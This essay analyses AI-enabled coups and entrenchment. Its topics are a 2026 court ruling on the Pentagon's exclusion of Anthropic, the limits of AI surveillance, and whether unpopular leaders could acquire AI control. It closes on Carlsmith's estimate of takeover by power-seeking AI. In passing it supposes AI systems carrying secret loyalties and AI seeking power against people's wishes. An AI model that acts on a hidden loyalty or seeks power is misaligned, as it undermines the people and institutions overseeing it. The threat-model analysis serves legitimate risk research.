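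The ruling makes an AI model's refusal to follow illegal orders a much weaker safeguard. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the court considered Claude's training itself a possible constraint on military operations. By that reasoning, a model trained to refuse illegal orders could also count as a risk, because the Pentagon couldn't be sure the model would judge legality the way commanders did.

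The decision may not stand. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request in November.

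The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis. Unlike the president and Congress, the managers of an AI company are not elected, so a company that can veto military operations has a kind of power that Davidson and colleagues also fear. Hadshar tells Qureshi that many safeguards move power between companies and governments in this way. A well-meaning company might build a secret loyalty into its systems so that it could disable them if a government abused them. An audit that prevented company coups would remove that protection too.

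But "all lawful purposes" doesn't specify who decides what is lawful, and people disagree about that during a coup. A developer's refusal also works only if other developers refuse or can't supply a comparable model. The Pentagon can buy from Anthropic's competitors, just as a general whose colonel refuses an order can look for another who will obey it.

### Courts and allies

Lin's ruling shows that in 2026 a court could still overrule the Pentagon in a dispute about AI. But judges depend on officials to carry out their orders, and officials do so because they respect the law or expect others to enforce it. If AI systems replaced those officials and put the president's instructions first, court rulings could go unenforced. Courts are therefore most useful before that happens, while officials still carry out their rulings on how the government buys AI and whose orders the AI must follow.

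A would-be dictator also needs allies until the machines are in place. Davidson and colleagues warn that he could later replace even his closest supporters with AI. The supporters have good reason to expect this. In Bueno de Mesquita's theory, a ruler has no reason to share money with people he doesn't need, and an officer who helps to install robots under one man's command is removing that man's need for him.

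Davidson and colleagues hope that this common interest will persuade powerful people to agree on safeguards early, while nobody knows who would be in a position to seize power. They also think many potential plotters would act if they happened to control enough AI, but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards to get that control. Modest rules could stop such people, but probably not a determined leader during a war, when officers may fear the enemy more than being replaced by robots.

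## Whether AI makes surveillance and repression work

A leader already in office could use AI to find opponents before they organise, which would be a quieter way to keep power than using force. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, and that police can use its predictions to stop opposition before it mobilises. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay for the Journal of Democracy, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI can help rulers censor the internet and recognise people they already suspect, but doubt that it can pick future opponents out of a whole population.

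### The calibration dilemma

A system that looks for opponents needs a threshold for how suspicious a person must seem before it alerts the police. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer opponents but accuses more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They expect rulers to swing between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and loosening it when the public gets angry.

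Because serious opponents are rare, even a very accurate surveillance system can flag mostly innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It flags nearly all of the ten, but also about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a threat. The police can ignore the alerts, which makes the system useless, or follow them up, which takes a lot of work and angers thousands of people.

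False accusations can also create opponents. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos* that authoritarian rule depends on people believing the state will leave them alone if they obey. In the example, if one in 1,000 of the falsely accused became a serious opponent, the system would create as many threats as it caught.

Obeying would still be safer, since an opponent has a 99% chance of getting into trouble and an obedient person has a 1% chance. A sensible person who knew these figures would obey, but people don't know them. Someone with 200 acquaintances would know roughly two people whom the system had wrongly accused, and probably nobody who was a real threat. The system could therefore look arbitrary to almost everyone while still being very dangerous to the opposition.

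### What a second check can do

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't solve this problem, because no amount of computing power changes the arithmetic of rare events. That is too strong. Suppose the police put everyone the first system flags through a second check that is also 99% accurate, and pursue only the people whom both checks flag. If the two checks make independent errors, the second clears 99% of the innocent people who remain. After *k* checks, the number still under suspicion is:

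innocent people: 999,990 × 0.01^k

real threats: 10 × 0.99^k

The last column of the table shows what happens if 500 of the innocent people look guilty to every check.

| Checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people, independent errors | Innocent people, if 500 fool every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 595 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 501 |

If their errors are independent, three checks leave about one innocent person flagged and still catch nearly every threat. The rarer opponents are, the more accurate the police have to be, but rarity doesn't make that accuracy impossible.

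Independent errors are hard to get, however. An activist's sister may phone him every day, visit his flat and lend him money. Any program that uses phone, location and bank records is likely to suspect her, so a second program with the same records adds little. The police would do better with new information, such as from an informant or an interview, but collecting it takes people. If an interview took two hours, ten officers would need about a year to interview 10,000 suspects. That is manageable if the system runs once, but if it flagged 10,000 new people every day, the interviews would occupy 2,500 officers full-time.

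Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human review to become a bottleneck for this reason. A language model could ease this by reading suspects' messages far more cheaply than an analyst could, although it might also misread the sister's messages. The police would also have trouble measuring their system's accuracy, because if they detain someone who hasn't yet done anything, they never learn whether he would have.

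A ruler who doesn't mind accusing innocent people doesn't need a second check. He can detain all 10,000 and get nearly all the real threats among them. Xinjiang, in western China, is the closest example. According to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), the authorities there combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. Outside researchers have estimated that the region's camps held around a million people, so avoiding false accusations can't have been a high priority. But a government can treat a minority this way more easily than the whole country. Detaining 1% of China's population would mean detaining 14 million people, many with relatives in the army, the police and the party.

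### Known faces and unknown dissidents

Anastasopoulos and Lian distinguish between confirming who someone is and predicting what an unknown person will do. AI is much better at confirming identity. A facial-recognition system can learn from millions of labelled photographs, and an officer can check a match in seconds by comparing two pictures. A system that predicts who will become a revolutionary has few past examples to learn from, and an officer has no similar way to check its prediction about a stranger.

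Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour, finding that mass facial recognition without strict safeguards violates privacy. They count this as successful resistance. The ruling set a precedent for the court's member states, but the police had already used the system to identify Glukhin, and Russia had stopped recognising the court in 2022.

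Police can also use known opponents to find unknown ones. Suppose an organiser has 500 contacts, five of whom are active in the opposition. The same 99% accurate system would flag about five active contacts and about five inactive ones. Half of its alerts would be right, compared with one in 1,000 when it scans everybody, because opponents are 1,000 times as common among the organiser's contacts. So a government can get useful predictions without solving the problem that Anastasopoulos and Lian pose. It would still miss people with no link to a known opponent, including those who protest for the first time out of sudden anger.

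### Hiding from the system and lying to it

People change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and activists in Russia painted their faces to confuse facial recognition software. Others invent slang, leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats. A program trained on last year's slang may miss new terms, so the police have to keep retraining it.

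Fear also makes the data worse, because the more a government punishes people for what they say, the less they reveal and the less an AI system can learn from them. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on this problem, the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

Officials have their own reasons to mislead the system. In China, local leaders' careers depend partly on keeping their areas calm, so they may leave unrest out of their reports. If Beijing demands vigilance, they may exaggerate threats to look loyal. Companies that sell surveillance software can also overstate its accuracy. Rulers may then trust bad information more than they used to, because it is presented as a precise score.

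These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but surveillance also weakens the opposition by forcing it to hide. Activists who leave their phones at home are harder to track, but they find it harder to recruit strangers or gather a crowd at short notice. Some information is also hard to fake. A person who praises the leader online still has to use a bank card and take the train to work. A local official may leave a protest out of his report, but he can't easily remove it from every camera and phone that recorded it.

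### Facial recognition and unrest in Chinese cities

The most detailed evidence that AI helps rulers comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. They could then compare unrest with police purchases in each prefecture, a unit of local government that usually covers a city and the area around it.

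Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. That makes it hard to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most AI are often those that had the most unrest. A simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protests.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Rain, thunder and poor visibility affect whether people gather, particularly when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. Police can't control the weather, so it works somewhat like an experiment. They used 18 weather measures to identify which conditions tend to bring unrest, then tested whether those conditions brought less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

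In a simplified form, and leaving out the study's other controls, their main estimate of how strongly the weather affects unrest is:

effect of weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI

AI here means the amount the police had bought by the previous quarter, in standard deviations (a measure of how much places differ) from the average. In a place with an average amount of AI, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable weather increases unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the increase is 0.69, a quarter smaller.

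The size of the effect is uncertain. With all the study's controls, the estimated reduction is 28%, with a rough 95% interval of 2% to 54%. The reduction was larger where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues say that a one-standard-deviation increase in the two together halved the effect of the weather, but the coefficients in their table imply a cut of about 62%.

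Two other results make it more likely that the AI itself suppressed unrest. When banks, hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies bought facial-recognition AI, it had no clear effect on unrest, so the explanation isn't just that modern, well-run cities have fewer protests. Cameras without AI didn't suppress unrest either.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that much of AI's power comes from people's exaggerated belief in it, and that their fear will fade as they see the system make mistakes. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The result for cameras suggests that fear of being watched is not enough, since visible cameras would otherwise have had some effect on their own. Still, people may have heard which cities had the better software, so bluff could explain part of the result.

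The study doesn't show that unrest fell overall where police bought AI. In average weather, places with more AI and cameras had somewhat more unrest, presumably because police buy them where they expect trouble. The study also concerns protests that a thunderstorm could prevent, and people with a deeper grievance might come out regardless of weather or cameras. Censors could have hidden some protests from the news, although the results were similar for more and less politically sensitive types of unrest. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't believe China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

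Facial recognition mostly helps police identify people and frighten them away from the next protest. The study is good evidence about facial recognition, but it doesn't test whether AI can predict who will become a dissident. Anastasopoulos and Lian could be right about prediction even if AI has already made Chinese cities easier to control.

Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Companies that won a police contract after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues suggest that repression and innovation can strengthen each other, with each round of purchases paying for better tools.

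### China's health codes and the White Paper protests

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of a system that backfired is China's health code. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an app gave people a green, yellow or red code that sometimes determined whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people got a red code by mistake and had to quarantine, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal.

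In 2022, rural banks in Henan Province froze customers' accounts after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned angry depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest, but depositors protested in July anyway. Anastasopoulos treats the red codes as a false positive because the depositors weren't infected. But the officials had a list of people to stop and hadn't misjudged who their opponents were. The case shows that such abuse can cause outrage, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can predict dissent.

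That October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. In November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to object to. These became known as the White Paper protests. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began.

Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as their clearest case of a ruler tightening control and then abruptly loosening it. But the government loosened its health rules, not its political controls. They themselves note that the authorities detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Economic strain had also given the government a reason to end the lockdowns. The protests are better evidence that heavy surveillance didn't stop many people with the same grievance from acting at once.

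Carrozza and colleagues add that recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise, according to the China Dissent Monitor, even as digital control has deepened. Many concern unpaid wages, seized land or pollution. The rise is evidence against total control, but Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how much unrest there would have been without surveillance. A government can survive many local protests about wages. Opponents who coordinate across the country are a greater threat, and Carrozza and colleagues agree that surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously.

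### Watching and enforcing

A mass protest is a different problem from a search for ten hidden opponents. When a million people are in the street, opponents are no longer rare, so the police hardly need AI to find them, but they do need enough people to act against them.

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women kept defying the law. In January 2026, millions joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, not technology, and say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

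Cameras don't help much once police have to make mass arrests, because the number of officers limits how many people they can arrest. Suppose every arrest takes two officers two hours. A force of 10,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could make at most 20,000 arrests a day. Arresting a million people would then take at least 50 days, even with perfect facial recognition, no resistance and enough room in the prisons.

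However, the government can wait until the protest is over. Someone who gets home from a large protest is probably safe if there were no cameras, but police with recordings can identify the organisers and visit them one at a time over the following months. If people know this, some will stay at home. Surveillance therefore helps the government less during a protest than before it, when fear keeps the crowd small, or afterwards, when the crowd has gone.

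Governments can also automate some punishments. A red health code kept people at home without a police officer at every door, and a government could similarly block a protester's bank card or train tickets. These penalties work as long as guards, shopkeepers and neighbours cooperate, but they are useless against a crowd that has decided to ignore them. Blocking the cards of millions of people would also halt much of the economy.

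At that point the ruler depends on people willing to shoot. Iran's use of foreign militias fits the idea that soldiers may hesitate to fire on their own neighbours. Unlike better cameras, robots could remove this dependence, as Tom Davidson and his co-authors fear.

### Evidence from other countries

In *Why does AI hinder democratization?* (2025), Chu, Chang and Lin looked beyond China and found that advances in AI and in information and communication technology hindered democracy in many countries over the past ten years. Rulers and civil society groups can both use these technologies, but the researchers argue that rulers gain more because AI is more useful to whoever has more data. Governments have tax, health, travel and other records that activists can't get.

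Suppose AI's value to each side is its quality multiplied by the amount of data it can use, and the government has ten times as much data as the opposition. If AI becomes twice as good, both sides benefit, but the gap between them doubles. Chu and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument and conclude that such advances let rulers in authoritarian countries and fragile democracies control civil society better.

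Their theory and the skeptics' both depend on the quality of the data. If frightened citizens and dishonest officials have filled the government's files with errors, ten times as much data may not be ten times as useful. Tax and travel records are probably less affected than surveys or social media posts. The statistical finding also covers AI and ICT together, so smartphones and the internet may account for some of it. A correlation across countries can't easily separate the effect of technology from other reasons democracy declined in the same decade.

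The direction of cause is just as uncertain for surveillance exports. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) reports that when countries imported Chinese surveillance AI during domestic unrest, their elections tended to become less fair, less peaceful and less credible. Imports from the United States showed a similar but less certain pattern. The commentary reports no such association in mature democracies, and it doesn't present the results as the effect of AI on institutions. The cause could run the other way, since a leader who already plans to rig an election has good reason to buy surveillance technology first.

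Carrozza and colleagues think AI matters most in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. China built its system over decades, but another government can now buy much of the equipment as a package. Governments that have bought this equipment or shown interest in it include Myanmar's military junta and elected governments in Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Once officials have connected a facial-recognition network to the national identity database, the next government may find the network hard to remove.

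But the package doesn't include everything that makes China's system work. Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge that the Communist Party also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which reach into everyday life. A government that buys the cameras without building such a network may know who its opponents are but have too few people to act against them.

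## Whether unpopular leaders need AI control or could obtain it

A leader who wants to stay in office against the public's wishes needs people to enforce his orders, and the less popular he is, the harder such people are to find. Many of today's leaders are losing support, so perhaps AI won't do much to keep them in power. Nobody seems to have published a developed version of this argument, so what follows is a reconstruction.

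Abramsky (2026), in *Trump Is Wildly Unpopular—but He Remains a Threat*, comes closest, although he doesn't mention AI. He argues that strongmen can do without broad approval but must keep key groups of supporters, and that Donald Trump was losing his. By April 2026, Republicans in Congress had begun to ignore some of his demands, and his former strategist Steve Bannon had stopped promising a third term. Abramsky still considers Trump a threat to democracy.

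The argument could mean that unpopular leaders will leave office before the technology is ready, that they lack the support to acquire and use it, or that they need it less. These claims can conflict, since a leader who badly needs AI may be the one least able to get it.

### How unpopular are they?

In November 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 32% of American adults approved of Trump's performance, close to his low of 31% in October (The Straits Times, *Trump approval holds near career low at 32%, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, 2026). Stagwell's *November Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026) put his approval among voters at 41%. Stanton's *How Trump's approval rating changed 4 weeks after midterm loss* (2026) gives a polling average of 38.1% on 1 December. Trump is much more popular in his own party. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Trump, Key Administration Officials and Democratic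 Congressional Leaders* (2026) found that 67% of Republicans viewed him favourably, compared with 34% of all adults.

Emmanuel Macron of France has done worse, with only 11% of French people saying they had confidence in him in an October 2025 Verian poll. But in July 2025, Morning Consult put Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's approval at 75%. Polls that year found that more than 80% of Salvadorans approved of President Nayib Bukele, whose party abolished presidential term limits in July. Russia's independent Levada Center recorded approval of Vladimir Putin above 80% throughout 2025.

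People in autocracies may not answer such questions honestly. In one experiment in China, researchers asked people how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any single statement. Measured this way, support for the Communist Party was between 50% and 70%, compared with more than 90% when the researchers asked directly.

So the premise is true of the United States and France, but not of India or El Salvador, nor of Russia as far as polls can show. The American case matters most for AI because the US government can buy from most of the leading companies.

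### Will they leave before the technology is ready?

Hungary's election of 12 April 2026 is the best recent evidence that unpopular leaders leave office. Viktor Orbán had been prime minister for 16 years and had changed the electoral rules in his party's favour, but rules that reward the largest party help a ruler only while he leads it. In 2022, his alliance won 54% of the vote and 135 of the 199 seats. In 2026, it won 39% of the list vote and 52 seats. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53% and 141 seats, enough to amend the constitution, and Magyar became prime minister.

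American voters also turned against their president's party. In the 3 November midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, a gain of 45, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three House races were still undecided on 2 December, Skinner reports in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026).

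International Business Times Australia's *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026) quotes Trump as "absolutely willing to accept those results". This is weak evidence about what he would do if he lost his own office in an election, as he did in 2020, when he tried to overturn the result.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the US Constitution bars him from winning another election. Macron has to leave in 2027. If the AI they would need to stay in power arrives around 2050, when the median expert expects AGI, neither will be in office. But in the shortest forecasts, very capable systems arrive during Trump's term, and keeping a leader in power may require much less than AGI.

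A bigger problem is that the claim assumes leaders will leave office when they are supposed to, while the worry about entrenchment is that some won't. *the easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rapid AI transition would make a leader less willing to leave. Elections restrain presidents partly because presidents expect to face voters again and know that their opponents may one day hold the same powers. If everything important might be settled within months, an election two years away would matter much less. A president might also fear that a successor would mismanage the transition or use the government's new powers against him.

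The essay lists Orbán with Hitler, Putin and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as leaders who hollowed out electoral systems without military force. Orbán's defeat weakens that comparison. A badly unfair system can still remove its ruler if officials count the votes honestly and he accepts the count. Erdoğan's government did more to avoid losing. In March 2025, police arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, days before his party made him its presidential candidate.

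### Can they acquire AI and get people to use it?

Research on democratic decline gives the best support for the claim that unpopular leaders couldn't obtain AI control. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way study "competitive authoritarianism", a system in which elections are real but the government abuses its power to tilt them. In *The Path to American Authoritarianism* (2025), they point out that Putin, Bukele, Hugo Chávez of Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori of Peru all had approval ratings above 80% when they made their main grabs for power. Leaders with such support win large majorities and referendums, and judges and party rivals are less willing to resist them. Leaders without it face more resistance, even from their own allies.

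Kurt Weyland reaches a similar conclusion in *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024), which compares populist governments in Latin America and Europe. Democracy survived most of them. Populists destroyed it only where institutions were already weak and an unusual opportunity, such as a severe crisis they solved or a huge income from oil, brought them overwhelming support. An AI boom that quickly made most people richer might provide another such opportunity, so an unpopular leader may not stay unpopular.

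South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law with little support and failed. Gallup Korea put his approval at 19% in late November 2024. On 3 December he declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly, and enough legislators got inside to hold a vote, which went 190 to 0 for ending martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

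Tom Davidson accepts that unpopularity is a serious obstacle to an ordinary military coup. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), he describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. He explains that soldiers belong to the society they are trying to rule. Robots wouldn't belong to it, and a robot force at the South Korean parliament wouldn't have hesitated. But Yoon would have needed to obtain that force in advance, and other people would have had to approve the money and orders.

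An unpopular American president would have similar trouble getting new laws and money. Before the midterms, Trump wanted Congress to pass the SAVE America Act, which would require voters to prove their citizenship and show identification. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Republicans repeatedly told him the bill couldn't pass. It lacked the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and too few Republicans would vote to abolish the filibuster. From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers. They could refuse to fund an AI system that answered only to the president, and they could call officials to explain what the government had already bought.

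But a president has many powers that don't depend on new laws. Another instalment of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Trump imposing tariffs, starting a war with Iran and prosecuting critics while his popularity fell. His defence secretary removed the Army's top officer during the war. Justice Department lawyers were willing to prosecute the critics, but grand juries and Republican-appointed judges threw out some of the cases. AI could help prepare such cases much faster, but it couldn't make a grand jury approve them.

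Congress can't always stop a president by withholding approval, as the Pentagon's plans for its drone command show. Courts can stop some of what he does without Congress, and his successor can reverse much of it, but both take time.

A ruler can also look for new supporters. The political scientist José Kaire studies how autocrats manage the officers, officials and party leaders who control the state. In the interview *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026), he suggests that China's AI industry could give Xi Jinping an alternative base of support. One of Xi's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state promotes firms that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines entrepreneurs who are too independent. Executives who owe their success to Xi might help him against established elites, although Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go.

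A small group of people builds and runs a government's AI, and a ruler can reward them well even if most citizens dislike him. Low approval therefore makes AI control harder to obtain mainly where the ruler has to go through an independent legislature, honest courts and officials who can refuse orders, constraints that are mostly absent in China.

### Do they need it less?

Unpopular leaders seem to need AI control more than popular ones do, contrary to the claim that they need it less. They have to cheat, frighten people or leave office, whereas a popular leader can stay in power by winning elections.

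A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Let *p* be the share of people who support a leader who intends to stay whatever voters want. The more people oppose him, the more enforcement he needs. The more people support him, the more officers, guards and officials will do the enforcing. Suppose that:

enforcement needed = 100(1 − p)

human enforcement available = 120p

The last column of the table shows how much each enforcer would have to do, compared with now, to meet the need.

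| Support | Needed | Available from people | Difference | Work per enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 96 | surplus of 76 | no increase |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | surplus of 10 | no increase |
| 41% | 59 | 49 | gap of 10 | 1.2 times |
| 32% | 68 | 38 | gap of 30 | 1.8 times |
| 19% | 81 | 23 | gap of 58 | 3.6 times |

The surplus disappears when support falls to about 45%. Each further point of lost support adds 2.2 to the gap, because the leader both gains opponents and loses enforcers. Falling popularity therefore gives him more reason to want AI. The outcome then depends on whether machines can do the enforcers' work before he has to leave.

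AI could make up for the missing enforcers by doing their work or by helping those who remain do more. At 32% support, software that let one official do the work of two would be enough, and AI may be able to do that for paperwork long before robots can make arrests. At 5% support, each enforcer would have to do almost 16 times as much, so the leader would need machines that can work almost without people.

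The numbers are only illustrative, and the model rests on two doubtful assumptions. First, it assumes that a leader must control everyone who dislikes him by force. Most of them will complain but keep working and wait for the next election, so he may need far less force than the model implies, at least until he cancels that election. Second, it assumes that soldiers and officials support him as much as everyone else does, but rulers choose their guards, pay them well and promote the loyal ones.

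Even with 32% approval, Trump has the support of about 86 million American adults. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, so in principle fewer than 2% of his supporters could fill every post. But he would have to use the trained people already in those posts, who swore an oath to the Constitution, or spend years replacing them. AI might shorten that delay by making experience less important.

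A weaker form of the claim is defensible. A leader who expects to lose and is willing to leave office has no use for AI control. In that case unpopularity reduces the danger, but only because the leader is willing to leave, which polls don't measure.

### From being liked to being feared

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many modern autocrats depend on being liked. They manipulate the news to appear competent instead of terrorising the public, and they limit or hide violence because open brutality would damage that image. This works best when the economy is doing well. If people stop believing in the ruler's competence, he can give up some power or rule by fear, as Putin has increasingly done since invading Ukraine in 2022.

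AI could be useful at either stage. A ruler who relies on his image could use it to write propaganda and censor bad news, although propaganda can't hide food prices. A ruler who relies on fear needs people or machines to carry out his threats, which is where the gap in the model matters.

A leader may therefore need popularity more to acquire his means of control than to use them. In Venezuela, voters approved a new constitution while Chávez was popular, and he filled the courts and the army's leadership with loyalists. When he died in 2013, his far less popular successor, Nicolás Maduro, inherited those loyalists. A leader with 80% support could likewise persuade legislators to buy an AI system that obeyed the presidency, and he or his successor could use it after that support had gone. This gives takeover-risk researchers more reason to worry about Bukele's ratings than about Trump's.

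Rulers also don't always use repression in response to public opinion. In Kaire's theory, dictators who open up their economies risk upsetting powerful insiders, who fear new competitors, so they crack down on the opposition to keep those insiders loyal. Mexico's presidents did this to opponents they had tolerated for years. So a ruler might want AI surveillance to please his generals, whatever the public thinks of him.

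### Rulers who stayed after losing support

Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, claimed 80% of the vote in August 2020. Hundreds of thousands of people joined the largest protests in the country's history, and police detained more than 30,000 people over the following months. Some officials resigned, but the security services stayed loyal. Putin offered to send police and lent Belarus money. Lukashenko was still in office in January 2025, when he claimed another victory with 87%.

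Maduro did the same after Venezuela's July 2024 election. The opposition collected printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines. The tallies showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about 67% of the vote and Maduro with about 30%. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner anyway, without publishing detailed results. His government arrested about 2,000 people, and the army supported him. He stayed in power until a US raid removed him in January 2026, and other members of his government kept running the country afterwards.

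In the model, a ruler with 30% support would need 70 units of enforcement but have only 36. Maduro evidently had enough enforcement. He would also have had enough in the model if 58% of the people he relied on had supported him, rather than 30%. Maduro's case and that of Iran's government in January 2026 show that a ruler can survive the loss of public support without advanced AI if the security forces stay loyal.

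The cases of Lukashenko and Maduro weaken the popularity argument, but they also make AI look less important to such rulers, because both already had enough armed men. AI would change more in a country like South Korea, where a leader has the motive but soldiers may refuse orders. It could also make rulers like Lukashenko less dependent on foreign help and on officers who might change sides.

Orbán, Yoon, Lukashenko and Maduro all lost public support, but only Orbán and Yoon fell to their own voters or institutions. The difference was whether the people who counted votes, gave orders and carried weapons would act for the ruler against the public. Their willingness to do so is a better guide than a national poll to whether a leader could entrench himself.

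### Offices, successors and company heads

Takeover-risk researchers reply more generally that the danger lies in an office and whatever AI is attached to it, both of which the next officeholder will inherit. A popular successor might even find it easier to expand a system that an unpopular president began.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten governments have AI capable of entrenching a leader, and that each changes leader every five years. Forty people would hold these offices over 20 years. If each independently had a 2% chance of using the AI to stay in power for good, the chance that at least one did so would be:

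1 − 0.98^40 = 55%

If one of the 40 were certain not to try, the total chance would fall by only about one percentage point. An unpopular leader's departure can therefore be very good for his country but reduce the long-term risk only slightly. A safeguard that cut each leader's chance from 2% to 0.5% would reduce the total much further, to about 18%.

Chinese leaders don't face national elections. *the easiest pathway to control is through executive power* names Xi as the person most likely to gain permanent control. It argues that his main remaining task would be to replace enough subordinates with obedient AI systems, which he might want to do anyway for administrative reasons. His approval rating would matter only if discontent spread to people who could remove him.

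The heads of AI companies never face voters either, and *AI-enabled coups* lists them among the people most likely to attempt a coup. According to the LessWrong essay, a company probably couldn't build its own military force without the government noticing, and its head would do better to take over an existing state from within, for example after the government had made his company central to national security. He might use a senior politician as a figurehead. An unpopular president with too few loyal officials could be tempted to accept a company head's help, and would then depend on him.

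Company heads do need somebody's support, however. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. They could also have forced him out by threatening to leave if he stayed, but such threats work only as long as the company can't run without its employees.

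## How much the doubts about capability change estimates of the risk

Anyone who doubts that AI could take control should think a takeover less likely, but how much less depends on their other assumptions. The doubt can lower the estimate much more for someone who expects AI systems to be hostile than for someone who expects them to be friendly, who already thinks the risk is small.

### Carlsmith's six premises

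The best-known attempt to break the risk into parts is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith published in April 2021. He estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. The systems he has in mind don't have to be superintelligent, but they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

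Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
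| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5.4% figure comes closest to an estimate of AI takeover because it doesn't depend on how bad the result would be. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note on the change gives only the new total.

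Capability matters mainly in premises 1 and 5. If both were certain and the other numbers stayed the same, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk would be about 20%, so his doubts about capability lower it by roughly three-quarters. His doubts about incentives and motives, in premises 2 to 4, lower it by a slightly larger fraction.

### A skeptic's version

Suppose a skeptic accepts all of this except premise 5, and thinks the chance that such systems would disempower humanity is 4% instead of 40%. The total becomes:

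0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.5%

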